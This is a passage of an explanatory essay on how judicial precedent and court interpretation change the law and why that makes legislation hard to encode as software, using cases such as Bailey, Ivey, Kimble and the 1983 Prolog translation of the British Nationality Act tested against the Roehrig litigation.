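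In the trust case, the recipient had acted in good faith, and the court still ordered the property's return. A later court therefore cannot distinguish the case on the ground that the new recipient also acted in good faith, because that would imply that the first court got the balance wrong. The loan is different because it was not part of the first case, so nobody has yet weighed it against the beneficiary's claim.

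This explains some habits of judges that are puzzling if their job is to lay down rules. Judges describe the facts at length, although only a few appear in the ratio, because they weighed the others too. They take little care over the exact wording of the ratio because the reasons are what matter. It also means that a lower court that distinguishes a higher court's decision is not amending the higher court's rule. On the rule view, the lower court would be amending it, and both Leggatt and Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, find it unclear why lower courts should have that power.

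Lamond's account faces a difficulty when a later judge thinks the precedent was wrong. If the judge believes the balance of reasons never favoured the beneficiary, almost any difference might seem to justify a different result, such as that the first case concerned a painting and the new one a house, or that the first trust was express and the new one implied. Lamond replies that the judge must ask whether the difference makes the argument against the earlier result stronger than it was on the facts of the first case. If houses raise no special considerations, the judge has to follow the precedent. This reply assumes that judges can compare the strength of reasons across cases while setting aside their view that the first court weighed them badly. Lamond acknowledges the assumption and notes that Alexander thinks such comparisons are not generally possible.

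It is unclear how much the dispute between Lamond and Raz matters for a program. McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that the core of Lamond's account is "extensionally equivalent" to Raz's, meaning that both permit the same decisions but explain them differently. If that is right, software based on either would accept and reject the same rulings. Lamond's account is still useful to a programmer because it shows why a database should record more than the ratio. If the database holds only the ratio of the trust case, with its three conditions, it does not record that the court considered good faith and found it insufficient. The program could then accept good faith as a new ground for distinguishing the case, which the precedent forbids.

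### Overruling and the past

A court that distinguishes a precedent accepts that the earlier result was right, while a court that overrules one holds that it was wrong. In the household, overruling would mean holding that Emma should have gone to bed. The second Raz/Simpson condition separates the two. A court that adopts the rule about finishing dinner can't honestly claim to be distinguishing Emma's case, because she would have lost under that rule.

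The rules on overruling have themselves changed a good deal. In 1672, Chief Justice Vaughan said that a judge who believed an earlier judgment to be mistaken ought not to follow it, because a court's wrong to one person was no reason to wrong another. In Leggatt's account, the strict doctrine of precedent arrived only in the nineteenth century, after Parliament had organised the courts into a clear hierarchy. When the House of Lords confirmed in 1898 that its own decisions bound it, Lord Halsbury conceded that this might cause occasional injustice, but he thought that a lesser evil than the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting parties reargue every question. The House gave up that position in 1966, so a 1900 specification of how English case law changes would now be wrong about the highest court.

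When a court overrules a precedent, the new rule normally applies to past events as well as future ones. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted Parliament to replace judge-made law with a code, called the common law "dog law" for this reason. He wrote that a man who wants to break his dog of a habit waits until the dog does it and then beats the dog for it. Bentham thought judges made law in the same way, because the parties learn the rule only after they have acted.

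Leggatt thinks this criticism has no answer if judges make law as legislators do. He argues that judges interpret existing law, and that their decisions change it because later courts must generally treat those decisions as correct. This view may make the practice easier to defend, but it does not help someone who relied on the old interpretation.

It does not help a program either. Suppose a program applies the trust ruling in 2020 and outputs the answer that a woman must return a gift. She refuses, the beneficiary sues, and in 2024 the highest court overrules the trust ruling and decides in her favour. The program's answer was consistent with every authority that existed in 2020. But the courts now hold that she had no duty to return the gift in 2020, so the answer was already wrong when the program gave it.

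The earlier notation c(d, t), for the courts' outcome on description d, includes only one date. Because rulings can apply retroactively, the outcome depends on both the date of the events, e, and the date of the court's decision, t, so we can write it as c(d, e, t). The program was correct when it ran, because f(d) = c(d, 2020, 2020). After the overruling, c(d, 2020, 2024) differs from f(d).

Programmers often handle changes in the law by keeping dated versions of each rule and applying the version in force when the events happened. This works for a statute that takes effect on a stated day. It gives the wrong answer for an overruled precedent, because courts no longer accept the old rule even for events that happened before it was overruled. The program would have to apply the current rule to those events, but also keep the old version, at least to explain its earlier advice. It should not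 reopen disputes that the courts have finally settled, since the parties generally keep the result they got.

Distinguishing has a similar effect, though it is less obvious. Lawyers usually regard the earlier rule as having been subject to unstated distinctions all along, not as having changed when the court drew one. On that understanding, a program that applied Jo's rule on the evening after Emma's request was already wrong about children with undone homework, although no one in the house had yet drawn that distinction.

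### Why nobody can list the exceptions in advance

Stevens gives practical reasons against writing all the exceptions into a rule at the start, which a programmer might hope to do to avoid later changes. A complete list would be extremely hard to draw up, especially from a single case, and reading it might take as long as deciding the dispute without it. People are also prone to biases when they imagine cases they have not seen.

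Alexander and Sherwin use a schematic example to show why even unlimited patience would not let someone write out a precedent's rule in full. A precedent has facts a, b, c, d and e, and the court announces the rule "if a, b and c, then X". A new case has facts a, b, c, d and f. The later court can distinguish the precedent by pointing to the presence of f, which changes the rule to "if a, b and c, and not f, then X". Or it can point to the absence of e, which changes the rule to "if a, b, c and e, then X". It cannot rely on d, because both cases have it. Raz accepts that a court may use a new fact like f. Alexander and Sherwin reply that there will always be such a fact, because no rule can be definite enough to dictate results and also cover every circumstance of every dispute.

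One need not accept their conclusion that precedents hardly constrain anyone, because on Lamond's account f has to be a good reason for a different result, and most new facts are not. But a court decides which new facts are good reasons only when a case raises the question. Until then, a programmer faces two separate obstacles. For facts already in the program's vocabulary, the programmer can list every exception a court could create, as with Jack's 64 rules, but can't work out which one it will choose. For a fact that nobody has thought to describe, the programmer can't even write the exception down.

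The missing fact is easy to add later, but adding it changes more than one line of the program. Each old description splits into two, one with the new fact and one without, and someone has to check whether the courts would treat both alike. Adding the loan to the three facts of the trust ruling turns eight descriptions into sixteen, and the court that creates the exception may have ruled on only one of the new descriptions.

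A drafter could instead end the rule with a general exception, so that the recipient must return the property unless some further fact justifies a different result. The rule would then remain correct however later courts distinguished the precedent. But a fixed procedure could no longer derive the outcome from the facts, because someone would first have to judge whether the exception applied, which is what the parties would be asking the court to decide.

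## How court decisions change what a statute requires

The French adoption case showed that an encoding can include every word of a statute and still give the wrong answer because it leaves out how courts have read those words.

In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), the inventor of a Spider-Man toy lost his royalties because of an earlier U.S. Supreme Court decision on patents. Stephen Kimble had patented a toy that shoots foam string from the palm of the hand. To settle a lawsuit, Marvel agreed to buy the patent for about half a million dollars plus 3 percent of future sales, with no end date. Neither side knew of *Brulotte v. Thys Co.* (1964), in which the Court had held that a patent owner cannot charge royalties for use after the patent expires. The Patent Act sets the length of a patent but does not mention such royalties. After Marvel came across *Brulotte*, it asked a court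 to confirm that it could stop paying when the patent expired in 2010, and it won. A program based only on the Act and the contract would have required Marvel to pay for as long as it sold the toy.

The Court declined to overrule *Brulotte* and wrote that its interpretive decisions "effectively become part of the statutory scheme". In the earlier notation, the outcome depends on the statute's text S as well as the case base B, so the function is f(d, S, B). The answer for the same facts d can change when a legislature changes S or a court changes B. Three judges dissented, calling *Brulotte* policymaking because nothing in the Act forbids these royalties. They may be right, but a programmer would have had to include the rule because courts had enforced it for fifty years.

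An encoder would see the changes that courts make as four kinds of edit, though one decision can involve more than one of them:

| What the court does | What happens to the encoded rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a condition | The "if" part gains a test that is not in the text | "Every" restraint of trade |
| Widens or narrows a term | An existing condition covers more or fewer facts | "Uses" a firearm |
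| Replaces the test for a term | The term gets a new definition | "Dishonestly" |
| Reverses an earlier reading | The old rule goes, along with the authority of the cases behind it | Patent licences tied to other products |

### Adding a condition

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main American antitrust statute, makes "every" contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade illegal. In *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court read it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

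- **The text:** if an agreement restrains trade between states, it is illegal.
- **After 1911:** if an agreement restrains trade between states and the restraint is unreasonable, it is illegal.

The government had argued that the word "every" left judges nothing to decide. The Court answered that the Act does not define a restraint of trade and that, read literally, it would either destroy the right to make commercial agreements or be too uncertain to enforce. Judges therefore needed a standard, and the Court concluded that Congress had intended them to use the common-law standard, which already allowed reasonable restraints.

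The argument that judges needed a standard is strong, because almost any contract limits what the parties can do in the market. The claim about what Congress intended is more doubtful. According to vLex's *Rule of Reason*, the Senate rejected a bill in 1909 that would have written this standard into the Act, and a subcommittee had warned that it would "entirely emasculate" the statute. That vote is poor evidence of what legislators meant in 1890, but it shows that the Court made a change the Senate had recently refused to make.

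Two decisions from the 1890s, both about associations of railway companies, contained language that ruled out any test of reasonableness. The Court did not overrule them, but it "limited and qualified" their language where it conflicted with the new reading, and said the earlier judges must have used reason to reach their results. Those results stood, and Standard Oil lost too, because the Court found its combination unreasonable. Testing the old encoding on these three cases would reveal no errors. The missing reasonableness condition changes the outcome only when a restraint is reasonable, and none of the three cases involved such a restraint.

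The new condition takes one line to write, but it is hard to apply. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Kimble* that courts applying the "rule of reason" look at the business concerned, its condition before and after the practice began, and the practice's history, nature and effect. It described the results as unpredictable.

### Widening and narrowing a term

The federal statute 18 U.S.C. 924(c) sets a minimum sentence of five years in prison for anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that trading a gun for drugs counts as using it. The Court read "uses" broadly, since the gun served as payment and nobody threatened anyone with it.

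The next question was whether a person uses a gun by keeping it nearby. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. United States* (1995) dealt with two defendants. Roland Bailey had a loaded pistol in a bag in the locked trunk of his car, and cocaine in the passenger compartment. Candisha Robinson had an unloaded pistol and crack cocaine in a locked trunk in her bedroom closet. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had weighed an open-ended set of factors in such cases, including whether the gun was loaded and how near it was to the drugs. It abandoned that approach, partly because the results contradicted one another, and adopted a simpler test under which both defendants were guilty.

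- **The appeals court's test, 1994:** a person uses a gun if they keep it where they can get it when they need it for a drug crime.
- **The Supreme Court's test, 1995:** a person uses a gun if they actively employ it, for example by firing, displaying or bartering it, or by referring to a gun in their possession.

The Supreme Court unanimously reasoned that the appeals court's reading of "use" made the word "carries" redundant, and that a neighbouring provision distinguishes guns "used" in a crime from guns "intended to be used" in one. Both arguments depend on statutory text other than the word "use". A dictionary would have given an encoder several definitions of "use" but no way to choose between them.

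Even the Court's list of examples needed interpretation. It included bartering but did not specify whether both parties to the trade use the gun. By 2007, five federal appeals courts had held that a person who accepts a gun as payment for drugs uses it, and four had held the opposite. In *Watson v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the four. It explained that a boy who trades an apple for a granola bar uses the apple, but nobody would say that he uses the granola bar. A programmer encoding the rule would have to decide whether "barters" applies to both parties or only to the one who hands over the gun, and could easily make that choice without noticing.

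| What the defendant did with the gun | Appeals court's test, 1994 | After *Bailey*, 1995 | After *Watson*, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired it during a drug deal | Use | Use | Use |
| Kept it in a locked trunk near the drugs | Use | Not use | Not use |
| Gave it as payment for drugs | Use | Use | Use |
| Accepted it as payment for drugs | Unclear | Appeals courts disagreed | Not use |

Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result in *Watson* but saw little sense in distinguishing the two sides of the trade, and would have overruled *Smith*. The other justices kept *Smith*, so the law now treats the two sides of a single transaction differently. Someone deriving the rule from its purpose would be unlikely to draw that distinction.

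These readings also affected people already convicted. One man had pleaded guilty to "using" a gun in 1990, five years before *Bailey*. In *Bousley v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court could still hear his challenge to the plea if he first showed he was actually innocent under the new reading. New readings of a statute can thus be retroactive, as overruling is. The change was also abrupt for those applying the law. Keeney (1995) informed federal prosecutors of the new test a week after the judgment, in a Justice Department memorandum titled *Supreme Court's Decision in Bailey v. United States*.

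### Replacing the test for a term

The Theft Act 1968 made dishonesty part of theft and several related offences in England and Wales, but left the word largely undefined. The committee that proposed the Act thought laymen would easily recognise dishonesty. In *R v Ghosh* (1982), the Court of Appeal gave juries a two-part test, which they used for 35 years. The UK Supreme Court rejected the second part in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017).

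- ***Ghosh*:** conduct is dishonest if ordinary honest people would consider it dishonest and the defendant must have realised that they would.
- ***Ivey*:** first find out what the defendant knew or believed about the facts. The conduct is dishonest if ordinary decent people, given that knowledge or belief, would consider it dishonest.

Under the new test, as summarised by the UKSC Blog, the defendant no longer has to appreciate that others would call the conduct dishonest. The examples below are based on ones the judges discussed. They assume that ordinary people disapprove of stealing from bookmakers and laboratories.

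| Defendant | *Ghosh* | *Ivey* |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor who doesn't pay on a bus because he believes public transport is free | Not dishonest | Not dishonest |
| A man who steals from a bookmaker and doesn't realise that people would call it dishonest | Not dishonest | Dishonest |
| An activist who takes animals from a laboratory, knowing that people would call it dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest |

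The judges in *Ghosh* adopted the second part to protect people like the visitor. Lord Hughes, who gave the judgment in *Ivey*, replied that the first part already protected him, because a jury can't judge his conduct without considering what he believed about the buses. His main objection was that the second part helped the man in the middle row, because the more warped a defendant's standards were, the better his chance of acquittal.

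It was less clear when the new test took effect. Phil Ivey, a gambler, was suing a casino for £7.7 million in winnings. He had tricked the casino into turning certain cards around so that he could recognise them from their backs. The Supreme Court held that this was cheating, and that cheating does not require dishonesty. Its discussion of *Ghosh* was therefore obiter dicta, and a High Court judge soon pointed out that *Ghosh* was, strictly, still binding.

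The Court of Appeal resolved this in *R v Barton and Booth* (2020). The defendants argued that it should apply *Ghosh* and leave any change to the Supreme Court, even if thousands of lower-court cases used the wrong test in the meantime. The court disagreed, holding that when the Supreme Court's judges unanimously direct other courts to stop following a Court of Appeal decision and supply a replacement test, the Court of Appeal must follow the direction even if it is obiter. It acknowledged that this modified the ordinary rules of precedent.

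A program that updated its case base by the ordinary rules would have kept *Ghosh* after 2017, and by 2020 that would have been a mistake. The courts changed both the definition of a term and the procedure for deciding which definition was current. Under either test, a program would still need a person to judge what ordinary people would think of the defendant's conduct.

### Reversing an earlier reading

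A patent owner "ties" products by licensing a patent only to customers who also buy something unpatented. In *Kimble*, the U.S. Supreme Court summarised how the law on this had changed since 1964:

- **In 1964:** if a patent licence requires the customer to buy an unpatented product, it violates antitrust law.
- **Since 2006:** if a patent licence requires the customer to buy an unpatented product and the patent owner has power in the relevant market, it violates antitrust law.

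In 1988, Congress amended the patent laws so that tying counted as patent misuse only if the patent owner had market power. In *Illinois Tool Works v. Independent Ink* (2006), the Supreme Court relied on that amendment to overrule its earlier antitrust decisions about tying and adopt the same standard. A programmer who tracked only amendments to the Sherman Act would have missed both changes.

Like the edit in *Standard Oil*, this one adds a condition. But in *Standard Oil* the Court kept the results of its earlier cases, whereas in 2006 it overruled the decisions that conflicted with the new rule. A programmer who tests the code against decided cases could therefore keep using the railway cases after 1911, but after 2006 someone had to check which of the old tying cases would still come out the same way.

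The Supreme Court is less willing to overrule its interpretations of statutes than most of its other precedents. It explained in *Kimble* that overruling any precedent requires a "special justification" beyond the belief that it was wrong, and that precedents interpreting statutes have extra force because Congress can amend the statute. The Sherman Act is an exception. The Court believes Congress meant the content of "restraint of trade" to change over time, so it feels relatively free to revise its antitrust decisions as economic understanding improves.

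### Strict liability in France

Court decisions can change what a statute requires even where precedent is not binding. French courts built a branch of liability on one sentence of the Civil Code, although article 5 of the code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide cases.

The sentence, originally in article 1384, makes people responsible for damage caused by their own acts, by persons they answer for, or by things in their keeping. For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read the reference to things as an introduction to the articles that followed, which dealt with animals and collapsing buildings. Anyone injured by another kind of object generally had to prove fault. In 1896, after a boiler explosion on a tugboat, the Cour de cassation began to treat the sentence as a separate rule.

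The decisive case was *Jand'heur* (1930), in which a company's lorry had knocked down a girl. The court held that the keeper of a thing escapes liability only by proving an outside cause, such as an unforeseeable and unavoidable event, so proof of careful driving was not enough.

- **The older reading:** if a person's fault causes damage, or the damage comes from their animal or collapsing building, they are liable.
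- **After *Jand'heur*:** if a thing in a person's keeping causes damage, and no outside cause explains it, they are liable, whether or not they were at fault.

The case also shows how loosely precedent bound French courts. The Cour de cassation had already ruled in the girl's favour in 1927 and sent the case to the appeal court in Lyon, which disagreed, as it was free to do. A second ruling, by the combined chambers of the Cour de cassation, settled the matter. Parliament wrote separate rules for traffic accidents in 1985, but the *Jand'heur* rule still applies to most other objects. The sentence is now in article 1242, with its wording unchanged.

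For civil-law systems, an encoder may need to record more than the reading that won. Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, proposes a format that stores the interpreted phrase, the winning and losing readings, the arguments for each, and the court's reason for preferring one. His worked example is a 2011 Polish case about a tax exemption that depended on "incurring the cost". The tax authority said this meant actually bearing the cost. The Supreme Administrative Court held that documenting the cost and entering it in the company's books was enough, mainly because that matched the accounting rules. Araszkiewicz finds the ruling surprising because textbooks teach that courts should read tax exemptions strictly and literally. The losing argument is worth keeping because a lawyer in a later case might use it to get a different result.

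He also distinguishes readings that give criteria for a term from readings that only list things it covers. The distinction is useful outside civil law too. "Active employment" in *Bailey* is a criterion, while firing and bartering are items on a list. A program can check a list easily, but the list may not help with something that isn't on it yet, as the dispute in *Watson* showed.

### Agencies and legislatures

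Courts share the work of interpreting statutes with other bodies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how government agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations, and how legislatures amend statutes that courts or agencies have found hard to interpret. Regulations appeal to programmers because they are usually more detailed than the statutes they implement.

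For forty years, the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron* required US courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. The agency could later switch to another reasonable interpretation, and in some circumstances could even replace one that a court had already adopted. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, and must respect any discretion that Congress has given the agency, but they may not defer to the agency simply because the text is ambiguous.

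Since the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, some regulations have become less reliable to encode and some court decisions more so. Before then, a regulation that adopted a reasonable reading of an ambiguous term was fairly safe to encode until the agency changed it. Now a court may reject that reading because it thinks another one is better. But once a court has settled the meaning, the agency can no longer replace it with a new regulation. The Court also said that overruling *Chevron* did not by itself undo earlier decisions that had upheld agency actions under it, so an encoder has to consider the date and basis of each decision.

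Legislatures can respond to a court decision by amending the statute. Congress answered *Bailey* in 1998 by extending section 924(c) to anyone who "possesses" a firearm "in furtherance of" the crime. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Watson*, the amendment did not change the word "uses". Anyone encoding the statute had to keep the narrow definition of "uses" and add a second route to the same penalty. Someone with a gun in a locked trunk still isn't using it, but may now be guilty if the prosecution can show that having it furthered the crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Watson v. United States Opposition*, filed in response to Watson's request for a hearing, said any disagreement between the appeals courts about "use" was of "minimal continuing importance".

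A legislature's failure to act can also matter, but it is hard to interpret. In *Kimble*, one reason the U.S. Supreme Court gave for keeping the *Brulotte* rule was that Congress had repeatedly amended the patent laws but declined to pass bills that would have changed the rule. Yet in 1911, the Court added a reasonableness test to the Sherman Act even though the Senate had refused to add one. A program could record that a bill failed, but it could not predict from that what the courts would do next.

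### When decisions make a statute easier to encode

Decisions also settle doubts, so a statute that people have litigated heavily can be easier to encode than a new one. *Brulotte* is a good example. The Patent Act does not mention royalties after expiry, and without the decision an encoder would have had to guess at an answer from the Act's purpose. With it, a court only has to ask whether the agreement charges for use of the patent after it expires. In *Kimble*, the U.S. Supreme Court called this "simplicity itself to apply" and set out several refinements:

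- The customer may spread payments for use before expiry over later years.
- If a licence covers several patents, royalties may run until the last one expires.
- Royalties for something other than a patent may continue. A licence for a patent and a trade secret could charge 5 percent while the patent lasts and 4 percent afterwards for the secret alone.

A programmer could turn all of this into a short set of rules, and most of the inputs would be in the contract or the patent register. Kimble wanted the Court to replace the existing rule with antitrust law's rule of reason. The Court refused, partly because the change would have made the law less workable.

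*Standard Oil* introduced a vague condition into the Sherman Act, but later courts held that some practices, such as price-fixing between competitors, are so reliably harmful that they are illegal without a full inquiry. A rule for those practices is much easier to encode than one for restraints in general. *Bailey* and *Watson* likewise resolved questions about guns on which the appeals courts had disagreed, and later decisions have clarified the meaning of "settled" in British nationality law.

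Litigation can make a statute's rules sharper, so the amount of case law on a statute is a poor guide to how hard the statute is to encode. But litigation doesn't always have this effect. The 1964 rule on tying was simple, and the Court replaced it with one that requires an investigation of market power. English courts have considered dishonesty for half a century without defining it, and in *Ivey* Lord Hughes wrote that judges must not attempt a definition, apart from the few rules in the Theft Act itself. He thought juries had generally coped well without one, in cases ranging from banking practices to the removal of golf balls from a lake at night. So even when courts can apply a term well enough, a programmer may only be able to encode it as a question for the user.

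Settled readings also last for very different lengths of time. The literal reading of the Sherman Act lasted 14 years and the *Ghosh* test lasted 35. The Supreme Court decided three cases on the word "uses" in section 924(c) in 14 years. We can't estimate an average from these cases, because they are well known for the changes they made. *Brulotte* had survived for half a century when the Court voted six to three to keep it in 2015, despite heavy criticism from judges and economists. Two more votes against it would have ended it.

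## The British Nationality Act as a computer program, and what courts later decided

In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules that a computer could run. The Act, which determines who is a British citizen, had come into force that January. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the program, a forerunner of today's projects to write legislation as code. Forty years later, the courts decided a case that depended on the Act's first provision, so the program can be compared with their rulings.

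### Translating the Act

The group chose this Act because it was controversial, and they hoped that writing out its definitions would clarify the controversy. It was also fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, "free of the complicating influence of case law". The program would apply written rules to individual people, and the group left aside the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning".

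The British Nationality Act program used Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions, as in "A if B and C". The computer works backwards from the conclusion. To show A, it tries to show B and then C, and continues until it reaches facts it already has or questions it must ask the user.

Sadri translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules, too many for their microcomputers. By December 1983 they had a working demonstration with about 150 rules on how people acquire British citizenship.

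Section 1(1) covers people born in the UK after the Act came into force. In plain English, the program's rules for it are:

- **Citizenship:** X acquires British citizenship on date D under section 1(1) if X was born in the UK on D, D is no earlier than 1 January 1983, and X has a qualifying parent on D.
- **Qualifying parent (citizen):** X has a qualifying parent on D if P is X's parent and P is a British citizen on D.
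- **Qualifying parent (settled):** X has a qualifying parent on D if P is X's parent and P is settled in the UK on D.

These rules took several attempts. The first version concluded only that X was a citizen. Because section 1(3) lets some other children register as citizens later, the group had to record the date and the section as well. The Act treated a man as the father only of his legitimate children, but under section 47 a child could become legitimate when the parents married. A man could therefore become a father under the Act years after the birth, so every rule that mentioned a parent needed a date. The group found that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy to make was "largely a matter of luck".

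Negative conditions were harder still. Prolog treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails, which is called negation as failure. This works well for exceptions, because a person normally falls under the general rule if nobody can show that an exception applies, but it works badly for section 1(2), under which a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK counts as having a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. If the program treated failure to identify the parents as proof that they did not qualify, it would deny citizenship to the babies the section was meant to protect. The group avoided this by having the program prompt the user for the answer.

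The Act does not define some terms, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program could assume such a condition was met and include it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The group considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases but decided not to.

"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" lists the parents' place of settlement, along with the date and place of birth, among the concrete, easily understood matters on which citizenship mostly depends. It does not include "settled" among the vague terms.

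### What "settled" means

Section 50(2) says that people are settled if they are ordinarily resident in the UK and not "subject under the immigration laws to any restriction on the period" for which they may stay. The group wrote rules for this definition too. Leaving out the special provisions for diplomats and visiting armed forces, a rule in their style would be:

- **Settled:** P is settled in the UK on D if P is ordinarily resident in the UK on D and not [the immigration laws restrict the period for which P may stay].

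The Act does not contain enough information to settle either condition, so somebody has to supply the answers. For most foreign parents, the question about restrictions is easy to answer. A parent with permission to stay for two years is subject to a restriction, and a parent with indefinite leave to remain (permission to stay with no time limit) is not.

The question was harder to answer for citizens of other European Union countries while the UK was a member. A French worker could live in the UK without asking permission, but only while she remained a worker or fell into another category that EU law protected. It was debatable whether this condition restricted the period for which she could stay.

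From 1983, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for nationality, counted people exercising European free movement rights in the UK as "settled", and so treated their children born there as British from birth. When new regulations on EU citizens took effect on 2 October 2000, it adopted the opposite view for children born from that day on, although the Act's definition of "settled" had not changed.

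Antoine Roehrig was born in the UK eighteen days later, on 20 October 2000. The Court of Appeal's *Antoine Lucas Roehrig, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2024) sets out the undisputed facts. His French mother had arrived in the UK as a worker in June 1995 and had lived there ever since. When he applied for a passport in December 2020, the Home Office refused it because he could not prove that she had been free of immigration time restrictions when he was born.

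She could have prevented the problem by applying for an endorsement on her residence permit that would have let her stay indefinitely. She had become entitled to apply shortly before the birth but had not done so. Her son's citizenship therefore depended on the legal effect of a right to stay that she had never needed to document.

### What the courts held

Mr Roehrig challenged the refusal in the High Court, where the argument was about two expressions in the definition: "immigration laws" and "period".

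His lawyers argued that his mother's right came from the EU treaties, so any limit on it did not arise under the "immigration laws", which the Act defines as the Immigration Act 1971 and any law with similar purposes. They relied on *Capparelli*, a 2017 decision in which the president of the Upper Tribunal (a court that hears immigration appeals) held that the phrase covers only laws made by the UK Parliament, not EU rules on free movement.

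*Capparelli* was an awkward precedent for them, because the president had also concluded that EU citizens relying on those rules could never be settled. The 1983 program would have derived the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If no immigration law applies to a woman, none restricts how long she may stay, so the negative condition is met. Mr Roehrig's lawyers made the same argument. The president seems to have assumed that only someone to whom immigration laws apply can meet the condition. An encoder who translates the statutory word "without" as "not" therefore rejects his reading.

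Mr Justice Eyre dismissed the claim on 20 January 2023. The *Practitioner's note on R (Roehrig) v Secretary of State* (the3million, 2023), written by Mr Roehrig's lawyers, explains how the judge dealt with the precedents. He would normally have had to follow the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Capparelli* unless persuaded that it was wrong, but he distinguished it. Mr Capparelli was born in 1986, before the UK had passed the legislation that later governed EU citizens' residence. That legislation was in place by October 2000, and the judge held that the new regulations were immigration laws. He added that if he could not distinguish *Capparelli*, he considered it wrong.

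Mr Roehrig's lawyers argued that "period" means a length of time, such as two years, and that having to remain a worker is a different kind of condition. The judge held that an earlier Court of Appeal decision, *Coomasaru*, bound him on this point. Mr Coomasaru, a Sri Lankan citizen, once had permission to stay in the UK for as long as he worked for the Sri Lankan High Commission. The Court of Appeal had held that this restricted the period for which he could stay, so he was not settled. Mr Justice Eyre found no relevant difference between that permission and the mother's right, and said he would have reached the same conclusion without the precedent.

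*Coomasaru* is in the law reports for 1983, the year of the translation. It concerned the Immigration Act 1971, but the Nationality Act uses the same words. Case law on an older statute can apply to a newer one, so although the group may have been right that no court had yet interpreted the new Act, a court had already interpreted part of its wording.

The Court of Appeal dismissed Mr Roehrig's appeal on 12 March 2024. Lady Justice Macur held that circumstances as well as dates can limit a period. She contrasted the mother's right, which would lapse if its conditions were no longer met, with indefinite leave to remain, which lasts until some positive step ends it. The Home Office's earlier practice made no difference, because a ministry's policy does not determine what an Act means. The UK Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal* (2024) records that three judges refused permission for a further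 appeal in July 2024 because the case raised no arguable point of law.

The answer had been less obvious than that refusal makes it look. In *Gal*, an unreported case from January 1994, a tribunal had held that an EU worker was not settled, for much the same reason. The Home Office continued to treat such workers as settled for another six years, and neither side mentioned *Gal* in *Capparelli*. In a case reported in 2014, a judge in Bermuda who had not been shown *Coomasaru* read the same words in the Nationality Act as referring only to a definite period of time.

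A major problem in building expert systems (programs meant to reproduce an expert's judgments) was getting experts to explain what they knew. Sergot and colleagues thought that encoding legislation would avoid this problem because legal provisions and past decisions are already written down. But lawyers and judges dealing with this definition still missed decisions about it.

### How Parliament changed the answer for earlier births

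Mr Roehrig was born after the change of practice, but his case created doubt about whether many people born before it were British citizens. If an EU worker's right to stay was restricted in October 2000, it was hard to see why the same right had been unrestricted in 1999.

The Home Office noticed this while defending the case. In October 2022, it paused passport applications from people who relied on its old policy. In the *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023), the Home Office concedes that its reading before October 2000 is "now understood to have been incorrect". According to ministers' statements collected in Parallel Parliament's *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Bill* (2023), about 167,000 people may have been born in the UK to mothers from the EU and a few associated countries during the relevant years. By 26 May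 2023, 95 passport applications were on hold.

Parliament quickly fixed this with the *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Act 2023*, which became law on 29 June and added section 50B to the British Nationality Act. Anyone who exercised a free movement right in Great Britain or Northern Ireland between 1 January 1983 and 1 October 2000 now counts as having had no restriction on how long they could stay. Different dates apply in Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. The new section is "treated as always having had effect", so the people whose citizenship depends on it have been British since birth.

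Mr Roehrig was born 19 days too late to benefit. PRCBC, the charity whose solicitor represented him, points out in its press release *Home Office misunderstood British citizenship laws over several decades* that people born on or after 2 October 2000 are still treated less favourably.

### Running the 1983 rule on Mr Roehrig

The case concerned only his mother's status, so his father can be left out. The program would need the following information:

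1. Was he born in the UK on 20 October 2000? Yes.
2. Is that date no earlier than 1 January 1983? Yes.
3. Was his mother a British citizen on that date? No, she became one in 2011.
4. Was she ordinarily resident in the UK? Yes.
5. Did the immigration laws restrict the period for which she could stay?

If the user answers no to the last question, the program concludes that Mr Roehrig became a British citizen at birth. If the user answers yes, it concludes that he did not acquire citizenship under section 1(1). The deduction is sound in both cases. The program would have handled everything the parties agreed on, but its user would have had to answer the question they were disputing in court.

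A user might not know the answer. If the program used negation as failure here, it would assume there was no restriction unless someone could prove one, and Mr Roehrig would be British. The Home Office instead refused the passport because he could not prove that there was no restriction. A programmer could easily overlook the choice of who has to prove what, although it would decide the outcome for anyone whose parents had kept no papers.

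The program could instead answer that Mr Roehrig is a citizen if his mother was free of restrictions. That answer would have been correct throughout the litigation, but he still would not have known whether he could have a passport. A programmer would also have had to foresee that the condition was doubtful, and the group had counted settlement among the easy conditions.

The table compares him with a child born in the UK in 1999 to a French worker who had no permission to stay indefinitely. It shows the answer a well-informed user would have got at different times:

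| When the user runs the program | Child born in 1999 | Mr Roehrig |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1999 | Citizen, according to the Home Office | Not yet born |
| 2001 | Citizen, according to the Home Office | Not a citizen, according to the Home Office |
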